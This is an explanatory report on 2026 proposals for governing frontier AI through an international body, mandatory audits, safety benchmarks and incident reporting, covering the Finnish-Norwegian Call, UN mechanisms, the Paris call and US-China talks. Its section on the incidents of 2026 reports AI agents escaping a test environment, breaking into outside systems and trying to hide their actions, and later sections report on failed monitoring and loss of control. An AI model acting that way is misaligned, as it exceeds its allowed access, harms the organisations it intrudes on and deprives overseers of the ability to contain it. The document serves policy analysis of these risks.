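# Global AI oversight bodies, mandatory audits and safety benchmarks: proposals for acting before a crisis

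## What the proposals ask for

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed governing these models through an international body, compulsory independent audits and agreed safety limits, all in place before a disaster occurs. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page statement by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sets out the core of these proposals. It appeared on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly.

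Twenty-two people signed at launch. They represented the European Commission and twenty countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) that the United States opposes global governance of AI outright, while China accepts oversight within the UN. More governments joined over the following weeks. The Moldovan news site Deschide.md, in *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*, put the number of states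 at more than thirty when Stubb and Støre held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October.

### The three demands

The signatories first ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test frontier models before release, and let qualified outsiders evaluate the models with enough access to judge the risks. Shortly before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, as the broadcaster CNA noted in *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The signatories call for the testing to be "mandatory", but they direct this demand at companies, which cannot put themselves under a legal duty. A legislature or a treaty would have to do that, and the signatories did not say which.

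The signatories ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust, so that oversight does not widen the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. Of these proposals, incident reporting has since come closest to being put into practice. At the October meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot programme to work out how to share such information securely. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and wanted AI failures to be reported "even if no actual harm has occurred" (The Independent Singapore, *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*).

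The most ambitious demand is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which added safeguards or other duties begin. The General Assembly has already established two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Støre had a stronger body in mind and likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

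The Call omits almost all the details needed to turn these demands into a working system. It does not define a frontier model or give a figure for any threshold. Nor does it specify what "sufficient access" means for an evaluator, or how bad an incident must be to count as serious. It gives the proposed institution no powers, budget or date. Some press coverage made the Call sound firmer than it is. The Jakarta Post wrote of "binding safety measures", a phrase that does not appear in the text. Hindustan Times (2026) more accurately reported that the Call creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory global testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate the details.

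This vagueness probably made it easier for governments as different as Iceland's and Bahrain's to sign the same document. It is also common in such appeals. An earlier one, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments for outright prohibitions. Its backers wanted any agreement to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent oversight body. But they offered their prohibitions only as examples and left the substance to governments, which Gizmodo identified as the hard part in *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. Diplomats have continued to produce texts, including one agreed in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November.

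### The vocabulary

People use several of the key words in these proposals loosely, and the differences matter once money or a release date depends on them.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, so today's will drop out of the category when better ones arrive. The category now includes the models behind the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but not an email spam filter. Laws usually set the boundary by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which a regulator can count without testing the model.

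A standard is a written rule, agreed in advance, for judging a practice or a model. For example, a building code that requires a smoke alarm on every floor is a standard. It is useful because the builder and the inspector read the same rule before the work starts.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or what it tends to do. The definition includes both because they can differ. For example, a learner driver may be able to keep to the speed limit during a driving test but still tend to break it when no examiner is present.

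A safety benchmark is a repeatable test with a pass mark, the score that counts as acceptable. A roadside breath test works the same way, with a legal alcohol limit that lets a police officer decide from the reading whether the driver may go home. Researchers often call any standardised test of a model a benchmark, with or without a pass mark, so a proposal may use the word when nobody has set one.

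An audit is an independent examination of whether a developer's claims, practices and models meet a stated standard, much as an outside accountant checks a firm's books against its bank statements. An audit may include new evaluations, but it also examines how the company ran its own tests and whether it keeps its promises between them. The launch documents blur this distinction. In the English text the signatories ask for "independent evaluation", while the Finnish press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists independent auditing as well as evaluation. A company could satisfy the English wording by letting outsiders test a finished model for a week, but that would not be enough to pass an audit.

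Finally, verification covers the methods a state or international body uses to confirm that other states are keeping an agreement. States want verification because they don't want to rely only on each other's reports.

### From standard to consequence

These pieces only work in sequence. Suppose that governments agree on a rule: no company may release a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. That rule is the standard. Testers then build fifty practice networks and set the model loose on each of them, having settled beforehand that a model which gets into more than two will fail. The fifty networks and the limit of two together make up the safety benchmark. The model gets into seven. (All these numbers are invented.)

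An auditor then checks whether the company submitted the model it plans to release or a weaker version, and whether it reported every run or repeated the test until it got a result it liked. If the company says its safeguards would stop a customer from using the model in this way, the auditor checks whether they hold up when somebody tries to get round them. Once the auditor has confirmed the result, someone with the authority to do so must act on it, for instance by forbidding the release until the company has added protections and the model has passed a new test.

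Without a standard, there is no way to tell whether a result of seven out of fifty is acceptable. Testing shows whether companies meet the standard, and outside audits mean they aren't the only ones checking their results. If failure has no consequences, a company under commercial pressure has little reason to take the process seriously. Each country may run its own tests and audits, but other countries need a way to verify the results before they hold their own companies back.

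The Call covers this sequence unevenly. It includes testing, outside evaluation and the writing of standards, and it gives verification to the proposed institution, but it has very little on the last step. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the institution would "convene states". The Call leaves open what the states might decide and whether a company would have to obey.

### The incidents of 2026

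Warnings about powerful AI had circulated for years. In the summer of 2026 governments also had events to point to.

In July, hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI software for other developers. (An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) The agents worked together, left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done, according to CNA. In September, OpenAI confirmed that software built on its models had targeted another website before the Hugging Face attack.

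Anthropic also disclosed in July that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Meta revealed that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems in a test, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

In each of these cases the intrusion happened during testing, which is awkward for a programme built around testing before release. A company could have complied fully with a duty to test its models before deployment and still have caused the break-in at Hugging Face. To prevent a repetition, a standard would have to cover how companies contain their models during testing. The "transparent safety protocols" in the Call could include such rules, though the Call does not spell this out.

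It is less clear how far the incidents caused the diplomatic push. The signatories refer to them without naming a company, describing systems that circumvent testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access. But Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG, as relayed by Anews, that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people inside AI companies. Those concerns had become prominent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at the company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent.

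After the summer's break-ins, Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary pressed for a network of national contact points to use if a developer loses control of a model, and for a team of evaluators whom governments have vetted and cleared in advance. Calea Europeană described these requests in *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, drawing on documents that Politico had seen.

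### Why people still say "before"

"Crisis" here means harm on a large scale. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of dangers such as engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation of people and threats to international security. This summer's break-ins at a handful of organisations were serious for the victims but far from a crisis in this sense, so it still makes sense to talk of acting before one.

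One argument for acting now is that models are improving quickly, an international institution takes a long time to build, and control may become harder the longer governments wait. UN secretary-general António Guterres said of setting rules for AI that the door "will not stay open long", as quoted in L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. The last premise is the weakest, because it is a forecast that rests largely on the judgement of informed people. Hubinger's 10 per cent, for example, expresses how worried he is and is not based on measurement.

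Wong's comparison with aviation does not depend on a forecast. Airlines investigate when two aircraft pass too close, even if neither crashes, because the faults that caused the near miss could cause a collision next time. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face already shows that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents, and it was partly luck that they did so little damage. The comparison assumes that small and large failures share causes, which is well established for aircraft but much less so for AI.

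The gap between near misses and real harm may also be narrowing. According to Deschide.md, Moldova was under a large cyberattack on the day of the October meeting, and the attack was "most likely" carried out with the help of AI. If that is right, people probably used AI to attack a state deliberately, which is a different problem from agents escaping during a test.

Some critics agree that action is urgent but oppose seeking a global agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. In his view, governments are losing control of companies, and the technology is a distraction from that. He argued that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion, with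 prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, as the Swiss financial site cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could enforce existing laws while negotiating a treaty. But the time a treaty takes is as much a reason to doubt that a new institution would be in place before a crisis as it is a reason to start early.

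## What an international AI body could do

Researchers have proposed more jobs for an international body than the three in the Finnish and Norwegian Call, and the jobs differ in how much control governments would have to give up. A country gives up almost none when a panel of scientists publishes a report, but a good deal if foreign inspectors can enter its data centres or if its companies need permission from abroad before they train a new model.

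Two surveys map these proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform and groups them into four possible institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. Both surveys compare the proposed bodies with existing organisations, and four of these come up repeatedly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. CERN is a physics laboratory that a group of states runs jointly.

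### The functions, from advice to control

The table starts with the function that takes the least power from states. Joint research comes last because it does not fit the order.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Closest existing organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Published research, company disclosures, experts' time | A report on what scientists know and where they disagree | IPCC |
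| Building consensus | Governments' positions, a shared assessment | A declaration or informal norms | G7, OECD, UN climate conferences |
| Setting standards | Expert drafts, proposals from states | Written rules for states to adopt | ICAO |
| Testing models | Access to a model, test designs, computing power | Results, with an account of how testers got them | None among the four; national safety institutes |
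| Sharing incident reports | Notices from companies and governments | Warnings and a record of what went wrong | IAEA, for nuclear accidents |
| Inspecting | Declarations by states, a right of entry | A finding on whether a state has kept an agreement | IAEA |
| Restricting | An agreed limit, evidence that someone has crossed it | A refused licence, an export ban or an order to stop | Nuclear Suppliers Group, for exports |
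| Joint research | Money, chips, scientists, access to models | Methods, findings, possibly new models | CERN |

Even a scientific assessment can involve bargaining. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues describe had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line with the scientists, and may change the wording only if it stays consistent with the underlying scientific report. This process is slow, but it makes it harder for governments to disown the text later.

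A declaration is not binding, but it can lead to firmer agreements. In 1998 Canada and Norway began an initiative on human security that grew to eleven states. Maas and Villalobos credit it with outsized influence on later agreements, including the Kimberley Process against conflict diamonds.

The pressure to follow a standards body's rules often comes from outside the body. ICAO's standards matter to airlines partly because, as Ho and colleagues note, states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack ICAO's approval. The Codex Alimentarius Commission cannot enforce its international food standards, but countries still recognise them.

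None of the four organisations does anything closely comparable to testing AI models. ICAO leaves the approval of individual aircraft to national regulators, and IAEA inspectors check nuclear material and sites. AI testers can run many tests through the same interface as customers, but for others they need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a government might allow tests at the company's own site but refuse to let a copy leave the country.

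Under incident reporting, states would disclose AI failures that may embarrass their leading companies. States already disclose nuclear accidents under a 1986 IAEA convention on early notification. The proposal for a Global AI Observatory, one of those Maas and Villalobos collected, includes a worldwide incident database in a standard format, so that a company in one country could learn from a failure in another.

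An international AI body could monitor states in more or less intrusive ways. The mildest is to have states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and checks whether a country has adopted the recommended rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Inspections like the IAEA's would require finding large data centres and sending people into them. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

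Some proposals go further still and would let an international body restrict the development or use of AI. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed an agency whose approval would be required for every training run above a certain size. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a body that could order companies to change a generative AI model or stop its use. None of the four organisations has a comparable power over private companies.

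Joint research usually costs states money but does not limit their authority. CERN does not prevent others from doing physics research. Some AI proposals, however, would give the shared laboratory a monopoly, which would limit states' authority more than any inspectorate would. The Multilateral AGI Consortium, for example, would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a global moratorium would stop everyone else from building systems with more than a set amount of computing power.

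### Four institutions and seven models

Each of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe combines several of these functions. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would assess AI as the IPCC assesses climate change. The paper describes the aim as worthwhile in most circumstances but says the commission might not easily reach agreement. Researchers had published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI, so the commission would lack the established body of science that helps protect the IPCC from political pressure. Choosing members to represent every region could make agreement harder still.

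"International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. According to the paper, the organization might write rules too slowly and struggle to persuade states to join. It would also have to keep deciding which models its rules covered, because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available.

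A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. Access may do little for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use the technology, and wide distribution could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. An AI Safety Project modeled on CERN would give safety researchers computing power and access to companies' models. The project might draw those researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and the companies might refuse to share such valuable models.

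Maas and Villalobos use more categories. Their models for scientific consensus, joint research and the distribution of benefits correspond to the Commission, the Safety Project and the Collaborative, respectively. They split the Governance Organization into two models, one for coordinating policy and one for enforcing limits. They also add political forums, such as the G7, and emergency response bodies.

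Each model has its critics. One objection to an IPCC for AI is that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Another is that climate scientists have plentiful data, while researchers who study digital technology often cannot get data from the companies. A political forum open to every state may agree on very little, while a small one may split the world into camps, especially if it leaves out China.

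On coordinating policy, Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, but their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards. If that still holds, a new standards body would do better to start with test methods than with statements of values.

Emergency bodies may act too late, since a dangerous system could already be in use before states can organise a response. Critics of joint research say that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, building the atomic bomb, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Benefit-sharing schemes may give poorer countries a seat but not the resources to use it.

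Enforcement has attracted the most pointed criticism. Some critics say that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material, and others say that states would never agree to such intense oversight. The IAEA also took decades to become the agency its admirers want to copy. It opened in 1957, and states were still adding to its verification powers in 1997. Howard, another critic, argues that central control over frontier AI would entrench the companies that already lead, an objection that would apply even if enforcement worked.

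These criticisms are hard to test because the proposals contain so little detail. Maas and Villalobos concluded that most of the proposals were vague about the features an institution would need to do its job.

### Why several bodies are more likely than one agency

Several authors expect AI governance to become what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Hatz (2025) reports this in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

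No existing organisation makes a good template for an international AI body. The IAEA is the most discussed candidate, but most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure uranium, while software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

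The functions also need different members, so it would be difficult to write one membership rule for all of them. A scientific panel is more credible if it is independent of governments, but inspectors cannot enter a country without its government's consent. Ho and colleagues suggest that broad membership suits slow work on long-term consensus, and that smaller groups of states may have to deal with urgent risks first.

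Maas and Villalobos observe that governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations instead of creating new ones. The Call also starts from existing mechanisms.

Overlapping bodies may duplicate work, leave some problems to nobody, and let companies seek out the most lenient forum. Some functions are therefore better combined. Ho and colleagues consider a scientific commission and a joint research project an obvious pair, because the commission could request research when it lacked evidence. Maas and Villalobos suggest looking at a combined regulator that both writes rules and checks whether states follow them.

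### What exists already

Bodies already exist for the milder functions, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the furthest along. The Panel and the Global Dialogue date from August 2025 and grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues envisioned, including the rule that it should inform policy without prescribing it. Its remit excludes military AI. Unlike the IPCC, it does not need governments to approve its text, and the UN cannot review its findings, according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss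 of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their employers, but some work in the industry, including Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary assessment on 1 July. The Panel (2026) reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It described the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". It also identified an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it.

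Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included in the report (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This requirement makes the report harder to dismiss, but a risk that experts still disagree about may appear late or not at all.

Shorter briefs on single topics are a partial remedy. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel concluded that several layers of protection had failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring. The panel also explained that better technology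 may not solve the problem, because greater competence reduces an agent's random mistakes but helps an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal to succeed.

The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. Its press release was less cautious, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at one company, even combined with wider research, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that, on the same day, several members warned against apocalyptic language and Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate.

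The Panel can publish quickly, but it has no power to demand a company's records. When the brief appeared, the UN secretary-general encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Panel also has to keep the trust of both scientists and governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority when they fail to do so.

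The Global Dialogue is the forum for building consensus. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the Panel's assessment came out, which left delegations little time to absorb it. The second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report as its scientific basis, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. An annual meeting lets governments compare approaches but is too infrequent to handle an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

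A network of government safety institutes already conducts shared testing. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same model, sometimes in different languages, and compare results. This work could help with verification, because a government is more likely to trust a foreign test if its own experts can reproduce the result. But the network cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

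Joint research on AI safety now has a shared agenda, but it does not have its own budget and machines as CERN does. In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together to update a list of the most pressing problems in AI safety, which became the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The organisers hope it will steer public and private money towards those problems.

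International efforts are more limited for the stronger functions. The standards organisations ISO and IEC had begun work on AI by 2023, but Ho and colleagues found little accompanying oversight or certification. Incident sharing among governments has gone no further than a pilot proposed by Singapore. No international body inspects frontier AI developers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have limited sales of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China, but they did so as individual states rather than through an international body.

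### One test result, three bodies

The hypothetical model from the previous section broke into seven of fifty practice networks, above the agreed limit of two. Suppose a national safety institute ran the test and sent the result to a scientific panel, a standards body and an inspectorate.

To judge whether the result was sound and what it meant, the panel could ask another institute to repeat the test, compare the result with those of other models, and consider whether the practice networks resembled those of a real bank or hospital. Weeks or months later, it would publish its conclusions for every government to read, leaving out details that might help an attacker. A panel with a mandate like the UN's could not recommend blocking the model, and the company might have released it by then.

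The standards body would use the result to review its own rules. It might find that companies were running this test only just before public release, after their staff had already used the model with an internet connection for months. It could then require the test before anyone connected a model to the internet. The new rule would cover every developer in the countries that adopted it, but drafting and adopting it would probably take much longer than the panel's report, so it would come too late for this model.

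The inspectorate would check whether this company had kept its promises. Its staff could visit the site, check that the model on the servers was the one the institute had tested, and find out who was still using it. They could also examine sensitive details that the panel would have to keep out of a public report. They would need an agreed limit to determine whether the company was in breach. If it was, they would report the breach to the member states or, if the states had given them the power, order the company to stop using the model.

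None of the three bodies could act until it received the test result. A company that ran the test itself might have no duty to tell anyone, and an institute that had signed a confidentiality agreement might need the company's permission to share the result. Governments could decide who must report such a result, to whom and within how many days, before they agreed on any inspections.

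## Who would found the body and who would join

The states that found an international body normally write its voting rules, choose its headquarters and decide who may join later. A body for frontier AI would have little to oversee without the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, but waiting for both to join might mean it never opens.

Governments could create a UN agency open to every state, or a smaller group could form a club and invite others to join. The United States and China could settle the main points first, or a single power could set up a body and lead it. Each route had an example in 2026. The starting times in the table are rough estimates for a first working version, such as regular meetings or shared test methods. Inspections would take longer on any route.

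| Route | Example from 2026 | Who decides | Earliest start | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | Guterres's appeal in Bridgetown | All member states, usually with one vote each | One to several years | No state by rule; perhaps the United States by choice |
| Club of willing states | Paris call | The founders, probably by consensus | Months | The United States, China and most poorer states |
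| US–China core | Dialogue and incident channel | Two governments, each able to block | Weeks for talks, much longer for limits | Every other country |
| Body led by one power | China's World AI Cooperation Organization; OpenAI's idea of a US-led body | In practice, the leading state | Months | The rival power and its close allies |

### A UN agency open to all

UN secretary-general António Guterres argued for the widest membership on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with credible independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists elements of the framework, including common approaches to testing,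 basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone.

Guterres was asking for a framework, which is less than an agency. Before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as a structure within which countries could build their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. In Bridgetown, Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one approach would suit every country, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. Under this framework, each government would still decide for itself whether an AI model was safe enough.

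If states later wanted a real agency, they could found it by resolution or by treaty. The General Assembly can create a body by resolution, with one vote per country and no veto, as it did with the UN's scientific panel. A resolution is quick by UN standards, but it cannot oblige a country to admit inspectors. That would require a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. The treaty could set almost any voting rule, and the choice would matter most for enforcement. If the agency had to refer serious breaches to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies.

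Even bodies without such powers take time to start work. The scientific panel first met seven months after it was founded. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are a more discouraging comparison. Shortly before the summit, governments merely extended them until 2028, as Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* noted. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his one-year deadline depends on a successor who may have other plans. He promised to advise that person to treat AI safety as a priority, but states had not yet chosen anyone, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

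A UN agency's rules would exclude no country, but governments can stay away or take part without committing themselves. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had made a commitment there. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding.

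### A club of willing states

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron had held a video meeting of about fifty leaders, technology executives and researchers. The meeting produced a non-binding text, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian government used almost the same title, while the Dutch government called the text a declaration.

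The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with a public repository for comparing results that are safe to publish. They also promise to share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, support independent evaluation and build in ways to shut the models down, as Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported.

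Press reports disagree about who signed, partly because attending did not mean signing. The official Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also includes four other organisations.

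Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Neither are Britain and Sierra Leone, though the leaders of all three countries took part in the meeting. Other counts differ because the call stayed open to new signatories. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill put the total at 17 states and 10 developers. At the summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

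Five of the first six states had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call in September, so France was the only new government among them. The companies were the larger gain, since OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the models in question. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

A club can start quickly because a government that dislikes the text can stay out. The Paris call needs no voting rules because the group has nothing to decide. If the members founded an institution, they would have to choose between consensus, which lets one reluctant member block a new standard, and majority voting, which might drive that member out. They would also have to decide what role the companies would play. OpenAI signed the same text as the governments, but giving it a vote on how its own models are tested would destroy much of the institution's credibility.

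The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

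Macron has since argued, in his message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. An American developer would then have a commercial reason to comply even if its government stayed outside the club. But France, Finland and the Netherlands share a single market with the rest of the European Union, so they could hardly impose such a condition alone. The EU signed the September Call, but according to Arab48 it had no official representative at Macron's meeting.

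Participants also differed on what should come next. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to make AI a leading subject when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so his plan could bring the club's ideas to the two governments it most needs, though either could then block them.

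### The United States and China first

An agreement between these two governments would cover most of the leading developers and would not require persuading dozens of other countries. Neither government could outvote the other, so each would in effect have a veto.

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. ABC News' *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others* reported that both sides described their approaches to safety and that the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Two years later, after President Donald Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

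In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each published its own version of the announcement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". The Chinese text used "AI" and said "in November". These differences matter little here, but if the two governments ever agree on a limit for models, they will need a single text.

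The channel is meant for incidents such as an AI agent escaping from a test at an American company and getting into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was an accident or an attack, and a quick message from Washington might calm them. But the company would first have to tell the US government, and American officials would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the channel to need its own technical staff.

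The published agreement leaves most of this open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

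Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

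The known result of the meeting is therefore an oral understanding that only the American side has described in detail. It concerns military decisions and does not cover how companies test or release frontier models.

During the same visit, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He also said he did not want to destroy its potential. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected global governance of AI in February.

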